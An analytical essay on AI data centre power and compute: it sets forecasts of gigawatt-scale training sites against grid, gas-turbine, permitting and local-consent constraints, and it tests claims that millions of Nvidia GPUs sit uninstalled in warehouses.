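Epoch's 6 GW lies near the bottom of the range. If chips improve by 40% a year instead of 28%, the 2024 calculation gives about 3 GW. If runs lengthen by 10% a year, it gives about 10 GW. The forecasts did not test whether suppliers could provide that much power. Limits on the length of runs might also slow the growth of training compute instead of leading companies to build bigger clusters. In another 2025 study, Epoch extrapolated a yearly doubling in the power of the largest AI supercomputers, which gives 9 GW in 2030.

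### When one site could reach 6, 10 or 100 gigawatts

The record for IT power at one site rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion data centre in August 2024 to 398 MW at New Carlisle in June 2025, and to 1,037 MW at New Carlisle in late 2026. From the six records up to June 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the record doubles every ten months (90% confidence interval: 8 to 13 months). When Epoch also fits the five sites it expects to set later records, the doubling time after mid-2026 is about 20 months.

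Starting from 1,037 MW in October 2026, the record would reach the sizes in the two forecasts at these dates:

| Doubling time | 6 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Mid-2028 | End of 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 10 months | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2032 |
| 13 months | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 | Late 2033 |
| 20 months | Early 2031 | Spring 2032 | Late 2037 |

The forecasts counted facility power, which includes cooling and losses. Adding 20% to the record to cover these would bring forward the dates based on a ten-month doubling time by less than three months.

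On the central trend, one site could supply Epoch's 6 GW more than a year before 2030. Aschenbrenner's 10 GW would come about half a year late, and his 100 GW more than a year late. The slower rows deserve at least as much weight, because two of the six records are New Carlisle exceeding its own earlier record, and the record has doubled only about every 13 months between August 2024 and the latest figure.

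Known construction plans also fall below the trend. Colossus 2's expansion to 1.5 GW in early 2027 roughly fits it, but the three record sites that Epoch expects in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. A larger site could still appear, but builders need 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster would have to start construction very soon to be ready by the end of 2028. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects above 100 MW announced since early 2021. The largest are proposed multi-gigawatt AI campuses whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply.

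The trend would probably break long before 100 GW. In 2024 the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had about 5 GW of peak capacity, and Epoch expected around 10 GW there by 2030. It therefore thought a training network on one local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 GW. The largest American power plant, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. Money is another obstacle, since at $38 billion per gigawatt a 6 GW site would cost about $230 billion and a 10 GW site $380 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five biggest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

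The record would also level off if developers found that they no longer needed bigger sites. That would not slow AI scaling at all.

### Training across several sites

During training, software divides each batch of data among groups of chips. Each group calculates how the model should change, and the groups combine their results before starting the next batch. The groups can be in different data centres if the connections between them are fast enough.

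The distance between data centres matters little. In its 2024 study, Epoch imagined American data centres on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. With about 0.11 seconds of travel time per exchange of results, a 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times the 2030 target.

Bandwidth (how much data a link carries per second) is a tighter limit. Exchanging results for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about five seconds over a single large network switch, which caps a 300-day run at about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. The cap rises almost in proportion to bandwidth, so companies can raise it by laying more fibre and adding switches. According to *Multicluster training*, a collection of statements by AI companies, Microsoft's wide-area network for AI carries up to 400 terabits per second,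 about eight times as much as that switch. By Epoch's arithmetic, that network would allow a run of a little over 2 × 10²⁹ operations if its full bandwidth were available between each pair of sites.

Companies have already used the method on a smaller scale. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. EPRI reports successful synchronisation between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, much closer together than those in Epoch's calculation. In June 2026 Epoch still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only at smaller scales.

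Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart is feasible. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, presumably because a single site is simpler to run. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described a training method that can combine different generations of chips in one run. In its experiments, training on a mix of chips running at different speeds produced models as good as those trained on a single type of chip, so a company could add older data centres to a run.

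OpenAI may be able to run the training job that Epoch forecast without a single 6 GW site. It is the listed user of a site in New Mexico and shares the Fairwater site in Wisconsin with Microsoft. Both are due in 2028, with a combined 4.0 GW of IT power, or about 5 GW including cooling and losses. If OpenAI had full use of both sites and linked them, it could come close to Epoch's 6 GW about two years early.

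## The claim that the American grid will stop the build-out

Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner both named power as the most likely limit on training clusters, and many people now think the American grid will impose that limit on the whole industry. They argue that the grid expands more slowly than data centres are built. A large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, but a new power plant waits about five years to join the grid, and manufacturers need three to four years to deliver a gas turbine or a large transformer. New transmission lines take a decade, according to Quartz (2026). In spring 2026 news sites reported that about half of the data centres planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. A few months earlier Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said he had chips he couldn't plug in. If grid power is the only option, AI computing in the United States can grow only as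 fast as utilities can expand the power supply.

### What the figures measure

The five-year wait comes from Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a survey of grid operators' waiting lists. The typical project that entered service in 2024 had applied 55 months earlier, compared with 36 months for projects built in 2015 and 22 months for those built in 2008. These projects are power plants, not data centres, and the 55 months include the time developers spend on permits, finance and construction. The median time from request to signed connection agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, according to Works in Progress.

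Most projects that apply to connect to the grid never get built. According to the American Public Power Association, 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and 75% had been withdrawn. The wait to connect may also have stopped growing. *Queues Are Healing* (interconnection.fyi, 2026) reports a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

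Data centres join separate queues. Utilities have no standard way of managing these queues, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, so a national average wait is hard to produce. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* reports waits of up to seven years in some regions.

These queues also contain many projects that will never be built. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had 143.5 GW of data centres waiting in October 2025. By April 2026 it was assessing more than 410 GW of large loads, over 87% of which (about 357 GW) were data centres. Texas has never used more than about 86 GW at once. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts 311 GW of the requests as phantom demand. Even the commitments by American utilities that Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) classes as high-confidence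 came to 303 GW in early 2026, nearly three times the 104 GW of extra connections that Smith and colleagues expect data centres to need between 2024 and 2030.

The equipment figure comes from another SemiAnalysis study. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the wait for gas turbines, and for the transformers that link a power plant to the grid, at three to four years, compared with a historical norm of about 18 months. This is the wait for a new order, and it does not measure how much equipment factories are shipping to buyers who ordered earlier.

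The claim that half of the year's data centres were in trouble came from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects. It forecast that 30–50% of the world's data centre capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to open that year. It counted at least 16 GW of planned capacity in about 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was late.

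Bloomberg applied the finding to the United States on 1 April, using Sightline's figures of roughly 12 GW planned there and 5 GW under construction. Other outlets then ran stronger headlines. *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) described them as "canceled or delayed". Sightline had forecast delays, and its figures are compatible with rapid growth. A record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026). If half of the 16 GW is delayed, 8 GW will still open in 2026, a third more than the year before.

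Sightline also seems to have missed much of what companies were building. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new American data centres in 2026, more than Sightline's count for the whole world. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and keeps most of the data private, so outsiders can't check the total. But it argues convincingly that a tally of announcements includes projects that aren't being built, such as Data City in Texas, whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026 although satellite images show no building work. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its own forecasts for the end of 2026 by less than 5%.

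On the Bg2 podcast in autumn 2025, Nadella said that a company that can't build fast enough near power may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time. He lacked "warm shells", which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* defines as empty data centre buildings with power and water ready. He didn't say how many chips he meant, and a shortage of finished buildings can come from slow construction as well as from a slow grid. Amy Hood, the finance chief, had been similarly broad on Microsoft's earnings call in October 2025, when she told investors that for several years the company had been short of "the space or the power" to install its chips.

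Microsoft kept growing anyway. In July 2026 it reported that it had added another gigawatt in a single quarter and was on course to roughly double its capacity in two years (Microsoft 2026). It also said it had nearly halved the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use in its largest regions. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48% in the September quarter (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). But Hood said in July that demand still exceeded supply, and gave no date for catching up (Directions on Microsoft 2026).

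### Connections and peak hours

A developer who wants 500 MW asks the local utility for it. Engineers simulate how power would flow through the grid at peak demand with the new site added. If a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. If the developer decides to go ahead, it signs an agreement and usually posts a deposit, and the utility orders the equipment and builds the upgrade. New power plants go through much the same process.

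Each step can hold up other projects. When engineers study a request, they assume that developers ahead of it in the queue will pay for the upgrades they have agreed to. If one of those developers withdraws, the engineers may have to redo their studies of later requests. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a new study raised a wind farm's bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened. Agreed dates also slip. Ontiveros and colleagues write that a utility may promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers sooner.

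Data centres also need power plants that can supply them at the busiest hours. The grid has plenty of spare capacity for most of the year. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity stood unused half the time in 2024. But grid operators plan for the few hours when demand comes closest to supply, and they credit each plant only with the output they can count on then.

Solar panels and batteries help the grid less than their capacity suggests. SemiAnalysis expects developers to add more than 20 GW of each per year. But solar output falls as the sun sets, when other demand is still high, and a four-hour battery can't cover a longer shortage. Ontiveros and colleagues therefore expect barely 15 GW a year of new capacity that planners can rely on, and they calculate that the country's spare capacity will run out by 2027.

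Their forecast of demand is very high. They expect data centres to add 84 GW in 2030 alone, not far below Berkeley Lab's figure for the whole of 2024–2030. Slower growth would delay the shortage, but one large region is already short. PJM, which runs the grid between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, bought about 134 GW of capacity for 2027–28. That is 14.4% more than it expects to need at the peak, but its target is 20%, so it is about 6.5 GW short.

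### Switching off for 22 hours a year

Since the grid is short of power only at its busiest hours, data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to use less at those times. Researchers at Duke University estimated in February 2025 that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual electricity use, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year (0.0025 × 8,760). The 76 GW would cover almost three quarters of the new connections that Smith and colleagues expect by 2030.

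Sitting idle for 22 hours would waste only about $21 million of the $8.5 billion that the one-gigawatt site costs each year. Some operators already accept much longer interruptions. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's own AI data centres have no backup generators and aim to be available 99% of the time, which allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year.

Software can often reduce power use without stopping the work. Fortune (2025) reports that the start-up Emerald AI and the cloud company Oracle did this on a hot day in Phoenix without degrading the AI computation.

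The Duke estimate compares demand with generating capacity but does not check whether particular power lines can carry the extra load. A data centre behind an overloaded line would still have to wait for an upgrade. Grid operators also have to offer something in return for flexibility. Texas lets new power plants connect before upgrades are finished if they agree to switch off when the lines are full, and its queue moves faster than any other. Elsewhere power plants can choose a similar deal, but 87% of the capacity requested takes the slower route, because plants that can be switched off lose the payments for being available at peak times. Data centres would instead give up only a little computing. Ontiveros and colleagues still expect most large developers to prefer their own generators, which let the developers control the timetable.

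### What an earlier start is worth

Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on the data centre's side of the utility's meter, and most of it comes from gas. xAI relied on gas turbines at Colossus 1 because the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened. Many developers plan to use on-site plants until they are connected to the grid and then keep them for backup.

Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for an off-grid site with one gigawatt of IT power would cost about $5 billion. That adds 13% to Epoch's $38 billion figure for the site itself.

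The yearly cost depends on fuel and on how long the plant lasts. One Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines, which works out at 8.3 cubic feet per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the one-gigawatt site would need about 59 billion cubic feet a year to generate the 7.1 TWh it uses. The table assumes gas at $4 per thousand cubic feet and money borrowed at 10%.

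| Yearly cost for one gigawatt of IT power | Grid power | Own plant, used for 15 years | Own plant, scrapped after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying the plant | – | $660 million | $1,320 million |
| Electricity or fuel | $590 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Total | $590 million | $900 million | $1,560 million |
| Extra, as a share of the site's $8.5 billion | – | 4% | 11% |

Maintenance at one or two cents per kilowatt-hour would add $70–140 million. Even so, a developer could scrap the plant after five years and pay only about 13% more per year for the whole site.

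Waiting costs far more if the chips have already arrived. If the site's $26 billion of servers and networks last five years, they lose about $5 billion of value each year they sit in a warehouse, which is as much as the power plant costs to build.

Holbrook and colleagues argue from revenue instead. They write that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, so a laboratory such as Anthropic could earn back the price of a power plant in about 20 days. That must be the top of the range, because the whole of Azure, which runs on many gigawatts, took in just over $100 billion in the year to June 2026. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, revenue would cover the price of the plant in about six months. This is why developers are willing to pay for speed, but they still have to find a plant to buy and a site where they are allowed to run it.

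### 75 GW on order and 3 GW running

In September 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of firm orders for behind-the-meter equipment to power AI, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. Holbrook and colleagues expected about 3 GW of American data centre capacity to run on such equipment by the end of the year, and elsewhere in the same article they wrote that 3 GW was already running.

The 75 GW figure is the generators' rated output, while the 3 GW figure is IT power. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators and has to power its cooling, so its generating capacity always exceeds its IT power. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of IT power. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 2.45 GW of generation for 1.3 GW of IT power. At those ratios, the 75 GW on order would support about 40–50 GW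 of IT power.

Only 6–8% of that is running or about to run. The running capacity would reach 40–50 GW around the end of 2030 if it doubled each year, or in 2029 if it tripled. Holbrook and colleagues expect it to at least double every year for several years. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that behind-the-meter power will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

Some of the equipment will arrive late or go to another site. Lenders want a signed customer before they finance a plant, customers want a credible timetable before they sign, and developers need money for deposits before they can offer a timetable. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027, although building electrical and cooling systems in factories can cut on-site labour by 63%. A plant that is not connected to the grid also has to match changes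 in the data centre's demand by itself. At Colossus 1, the GPUs' power draw jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a generator's shaft, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth it.

### Turbines, gas and air permits

Turbine makers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Some of their orders are speculative, placed by buyers who have no site for the turbines and later sell their places in the queue. In one such sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the factory price, or 46% more with all costs included. If the whole $5 billion plant cost 46% more, the site's total cost would rise by another $2.3 billion, or about 5%.

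Higher prices are also bringing in new suppliers. Utilities rarely buy piston engines, so manufacturers can sell most of their output to data centres. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the engines at the Shackelford site, plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres in 2025 and 22 a year later. Off-grid plants still need transformers and switchgear, and compete for them with utilities and with the data centres' own electrical systems.

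Gas itself is plentiful. If the equipment on order ends up supporting 40–50 GW of IT power at Epoch's usual utilisation, it will burn 6.5–8 billion cubic feet a day, roughly 6–8% of American production. That extra demand could raise prices for everyone, as could foreign demand for American liquefied gas when supplies from the Persian Gulf run short. Higher prices would have little effect on data centres. Each extra dollar per thousand cubic feet costs the one-gigawatt site $59 million a year, so if gas tripled from $4 to $12, the site's yearly cost would rise by 5.6%. Households and factories would be affected much more.

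Getting the gas to the site is harder. A 13-mile Louisiana pipeline for power plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus will take 19 months from federal application to first gas. The Texas campus has contracted for enough gas to run 750 MW but has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW, about seven times as much.

Air pollution affects the build-out mainly through permits. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a full review, with air-quality modelling and public comment, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250 MW plant with good emission controls, running all year, emits about 241 tons. A gigawatt plant would emit almost four times the threshold. In places that already fail federal air standards, the threshold is lower. It is 100 tons in Northern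 Virginia and Phoenix, and 25 in Dallas and Houston, where a plant of about 26 MW would reach it.

Developers have several ways around the rules. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, xAI put its power plant across the state line in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court. Such a plant at the one-gigawatt site would release about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which the 250-ton threshold does not cover.

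Fuel cells make electricity from gas without a flame and emit far less nitrogen oxide than turbines. Project Jupiter switched to them after first proposing two adjacent turbine plants. The developer had asked for a limit on each plant just under the 250-ton threshold, and state officials objected that they could not enforce limits so close to it. The state received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing, and in April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications. The fuel cells should emit about 37 tons a year, 92% less than the turbines.

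Even then the project stalled. The state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in August New Mexico's Supreme Court suspended the air-permit proceedings. The timetable remains uncertain. In June SemiAnalysis expected the first power in 2029, but in September it expected the first gas in spring 2027 and full output by mid-2028.

### Local consent

A developer needs local permission whether its electricity comes from the grid or from its own plant, and a plant on the site gives neighbours more to object to. Up to mid-2026, objections seldom stopped large projects that already had money and equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues reviewed cancelled proposals in more than 20 states, including one that the developer Compass withdrew in Prince William County, Virginia, and several in Georgia that were denied rezoning. Nearly all of these projects had neither equipment on order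 nor a grid agreement. Legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause construction by April 2026, and at least four Indiana counties had passed pauses, but none of those counties had any data centres. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 MW of data centres planned.

Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that opposition usually delays a well-funded project by months instead of stopping it. Project Jupiter is consistent with this so far, though its delay may be longer than they suggest. Their evidence also ends in June, before voters had much of a say.

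On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the industry lost nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons. The results are strong evidence that the number of places willing to host data centres is shrinking. They are only weak evidence that national growth will stop, because each vote binds one town or county and a developer can usually look for another site.

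Money solves this problem less reliably than it solves the electricity problem. A company can outbid other buyers for power, but offering a town tax revenue or paying for its water pipes doesn't guarantee a favourable vote. Refusals also push projects towards the places that remain open, above all Texas, where permits for gas plants are easier to get and developers can often build their own pipelines. That concentrates demand for workers, pipelines and grid connections there.

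The federal government has concentrated on the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to speed up connections for users above 20 MW, and the commission has issued orders in response. Those orders can shorten a utility's queue, but counties and towns still decide whether to rezone the land.

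## Counting shipped GPUs against finished data centres

Nvidia's sales kept growing through 2025 and 2026 while many data centres opened late, so some people concluded that buyers must be storing GPUs they can't use. Michael Burry, the investor who forecast the 2008 American housing collapse, publicised this argument in December 2025. Edward Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, estimated in May 2026 that two million GPUs were sitting in warehouses. If he were right, measures of AI scaling based on chip sales would overstate the computing power in use.

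### The thread that Burry shared

The argument came from Kakashii, a user of the social network X, and the forum post *RE: Data Centre news* (2025) reproduces the arithmetic. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. If 65–70% of them went to American data centres, the country had received 3.9–4.2 million, which would need 8.5–11 GW. American builders had added 3.8–4.2 GW of data centre capacity in 2024 and an estimated 4.5–5.0 GW in 2025, or about 8.5 GW in total. The Blackwells would therefore barely fit even if every new data centre held nothing else, leaving no room for chips from AMD and Google.

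According to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Asks For Photos Of Warehoused Nvidia GPUs*, Burry shared the thread and asked X users for proof that someone was storing GPUs "in mass quantities". He wrote that some people had contacted him but he needed more.

### Two dies in one package

A Blackwell GPU contains two dies (pieces of silicon) joined in one package. Buyers install packages, and most people mean the package when they say "GPU", but Huang's figure of 6 million counted dies. In the speech where he gave that figure, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he said that each Blackwell "has two GPUs in it in one large package". Nvidia had therefore shipped 3 million packages.

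Huang had counted dies as GPUs before. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that in March he compared the 1.3 million GPUs that the four largest cloud companies bought in 2024 with the 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs, in 1.8 million packages, that they had already bought in 2025. Counting dies doubles the ratio between the two figures, because each package of the previous generation, Hopper, held only one die. SemiAnalysis called the practice a new rule of "Jensen math" and predicted that it would confuse everyone. The practice did cause confusion in October, when Huang gave the 6 million figure a few sentences before he mentioned the two dies. The summary printed above the transcript refers to 6 million "units".

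Nvidia's revenue also fits 3 million packages better than 6 million. Kakashii noticed that the company's $111 billion of data centre revenue since the Blackwell launch, plus more than $10 billion from the quarter before, would pay for only about 4 million GPUs. Dividing $121 billion by 6 million gives about $20,000 each, less than the $25,000–30,000 that buyers paid for an older H100. Dividing it by 3 million gives about $40,000, a plausible price for a faster chip.

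Kakashii's power estimate comes to 2.2–2.6 kilowatts per GPU. That is about right for a whole package with its share of the server and cooling, so the estimate is based on twice as many packages as Nvidia had shipped. Halving the estimate gives 4.3–5.5 GW, well below the 8.5 GW of new capacity.

### The other inputs

Zitron puts the rated power of a Blackwell package at about 1,200 watts. With Epoch AI's overhead factors for the server (1.53) and shared equipment (1.14), each package needs 2.1 kW of IT power, so 3 million packages worldwide need 6.3 GW. Cooling and losses raise the peak by another 20–40%.

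The assumed American share was slightly low. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huang left China out of his figures, so the American share of the 3 million could be as high as 80% (72 ÷ 90). At that share, the Blackwells in the United States would need 4.5–5.0 GW of IT power, or 5.4–7.0 GW with cooling and losses. The 8.5 GW of new capacity exceeds both ranges, though Kakashii did not state whether it was IT power or facility power.

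Not all of that capacity was available for Blackwells, because much of the space built in 2024 went to Hopper GPUs, which Nvidia was still selling in large numbers. Counting only the 4.5–5.0 GW added in 2025 is a stricter test. But operators also put some Blackwells into older buildings, where they may have replaced older machines. Zitron thinks such conversions account for most of the Blackwells now running, but no company publishes the number, and many older halls lack the power and cooling that Blackwells need.

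The last input is how long chips take to start running after they are sold. Huang's figure of 6 million chips covered about three and a half quarters of production up to late October. If installation takes one quarter, about 90% of those chips could be running by the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, the share is at most 63%, and probably lower because shipments were rising.

| Step | Power needed in the United States |
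|---|---|
| Kakashii's estimate | 8.5–11 GW |
| The same, for 3 million packages | 4.3–5.5 GW |
| With Epoch AI's overheads and a 72–80% American share | 4.5–5.0 GW of IT power, 5.4–7.0 GW of facility power |
| Chips installed by the end of 2025 | 2.8–4.6 GW of IT power, 3.4–6.4 GW of facility power |
| Capacity added in 2025, by Kakashii's figures | 4.5–5.0 GW |

The corrected figures still leave little room for other companies' chips in 2025, so space was probably tight. That fits Nadella's complaint that autumn about chips he couldn't plug in. But the figures do not imply that millions of GPUs had no data centre to house them.

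### Zitron's case

In *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (March 2026), Zitron compared Nvidia's American sales with the data centre capacity that opened in North America in 2025. The property firm CBRE had counted 2.7 GW of newly occupied, revenue-producing space, which Zitron rounded up to 3 GW of IT power. At $30 million of GPUs and related hardware per megawatt, that space would hold $90 billion of equipment. Nvidia had sold about $135 billion of data centre products to American customers in its financial year ending January 2026. Zitron concluded that a third of it was still uninstalled, and that installing three months' worth of sales now took about six months.

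A third of a year's sales is four months of sales at the average rate, and less at the higher rate Nvidia had reached by year-end. If chips take one or two quarters to install, at least that much equipment should be on its way into service at any time.

The 3 GW figure is also probably too low. CBRE's count leaves out Columbus, Ohio, and southern Virginia, both major construction areas. Amazon's New Carlisle campus and the first two buildings of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, together had about 0.6 GW of IT power in 2025, a fifth of Zitron's total for the continent. Another property firm, Avison Young, counted 5.4 GW in leased data centres alone, though its total includes buildings that tenants had only committed to rent.

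In May, Zitron made a stronger claim in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At. He accepted that 6 million GPUs meant 3 million packages but wrote that fewer than a million of those were in service. He had spent a week searching for data centres that broke ground in 2023 or 2024 and had since opened, and found very few. A 60 MW site in Reno took 26 months from announcement to operation. A 36 MW campus in Santa Clara opened 32 months after groundbreaking, more than a year late.

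Much of the article concerns Microsoft, which said it had added about a gigawatt in each of the two previous quarters. Zitron relied on the company's community pages, local news, permits and notes on satellite images, and did not visit the sites. At Fairwater, Microsoft's best-known AI project, he found at most 117 MW running in Wisconsin and 225 MW in Atlanta. He then checked more than a dozen other Microsoft projects, from North Carolina to Wales and Brazil, and found none that had clearly opened. When he asked whether the added gigawatt meant working capacity, Microsoft's public relations firm promised an answer but did not send one.

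The search shows that Microsoft's new campuses are slow to finish, but it is weak evidence about the company's total capacity. Many of the projects broke ground in 2024 or later, and Zitron estimates that a site above 50 MW takes 18 to 36 months to build. Capacity that opened in early 2026 would mostly come from earlier projects, extensions to existing campuses and rented buildings. Microsoft provides 67% of the revenue of CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and roughly doubled its active power during 2025, from 420 to 850 MW. Zitron mentions both extensions and rented space but doubts that they could account for several gigawatts.

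He also miscalculated how many H100s Microsoft's claimed 4 GW over two years would power. His figure of 284,600 allows 10.4 kilowatts per chip, which is what a server with eight of them needs. The correct figure is about 2.3 million.

Uninstalled chips are a stockpile only if they have waited longer than installation normally takes. If installation takes one or two quarters, 4–8 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, or 1.6–3.2 million Blackwells at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. A large number of uninstalled chips is therefore normal when sales are growing this fast. But Nvidia had shipped the 3 million packages in Zitron's estimate at least six months before he wrote, so if two million were still in storage, something had gone wrong.

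Some chips do wait longer. Lockwood (2026) notes in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft ran its first racks of GB200s, a Blackwell product, in October 2024, while OpenAI released the first model trained partly on GB200s in December 2025, and infers that new chips take about a year to start earning revenue. This probably overstates the delay for most chips, because developers spend months training and testing a model before releasing it, and they can use the same machines for experiments or to answer users' requests.

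### Inventories and depreciation

Nvidia's inventory rose from $15.0 billion to $19.8 billion in one quarter in late 2025, which some critics took as a sign of unsold chips. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* quotes a company memo explaining that the total includes raw materials and unfinished products. Nvidia records a sale when it ships a product, so GPUs in a customer's warehouse would not appear in its inventory. Customers pay after an average of 53 days. In May, Burry wrote in *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (2026) that inventory "does not stand out". He now argues instead that a temporary phase of training and benchmarking is distorting demand.

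Customers' accounts are more informative, because a company starts depreciating equipment only when it puts it into service. Zitron suggests using depreciation to estimate how much capacity has opened. Microsoft's depreciation rose from $9.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $10.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If servers last six years, or 24 quarters, the extra $0.97 billion corresponds to $23 billion of new equipment. At Epoch's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, that is 0.9 GW, close to the gigawatt Microsoft said it added that quarter.

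Zitron reached the opposite conclusion because he expected a gigawatt to add at least $2 billion to quarterly depreciation. Over six years that would be $48 billion, more than Epoch's cost for a one-gigawatt site, including the building. My calculation is rough, because part of Microsoft's increase came from buildings and ordinary servers, and equipment that had reached the end of its accounting life lowered the total. But it is hard to reconcile with Zitron's view that the big cloud companies have each added no more than a few hundred megawatts since 2023.

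The same method tests his figure of one million Blackwells in service. Over the year to early 2026, quarterly depreciation rose by 23.9% at Microsoft and 34.9% at Meta, a combined increase of about $3.5 billion, which corresponds to $84 billion of equipment. Bernstein prices a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at $5.9 million, or $82,000 per GPU, so $84 billion would buy about a million. If only half of the money went on Blackwells, the two companies installed 500,000. Oracle had about 100,000 more running in Abilene, and CoreWeave's extra 430 MW would support about 160,000. That would leave fewer than 250,000 of his million for xAI, Google, Amazon and every other buyer.

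Zitron cites two real stockpiles. The server maker Supermicro was left with about $1.4 billion of Blackwell GPUs when Oracle cancelled an order. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had imported $2.4 billion of Blackwell circuit boards. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found those boards in warehouses more than half a year after Megaspeed imported them. At the $50,000 per GPU that Zitron uses, the two stockpiles would contain about 76,000 GPUs, less than 4% of two million.

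Storing two million GPUs for a year would also waste around $50 billion. They would have cost $100 billion, and according to an analysis that Lockwood cites, the value of a GPU's computing time falls by about half in one year and by 70–80% in two. Zitron replies in effect that buyers are behaving irrationally, and suspects that Nvidia is selling chips years before customers can use them.

### What the satellites show

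Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. In a count of 99 sites, it puts total facility capacity at 20.4 GW. Zitron wrote in May that he would be surprised if more than 3 GW had opened anywhere in two years. Even allowing for capacity that opened before that period or after he wrote, Epoch's total would have to be several times too high for him to be right. But the images can't show where the other 56% of the computing power is. Most of it is probably in smaller or unidentified data centres, and some must be waiting for installation.

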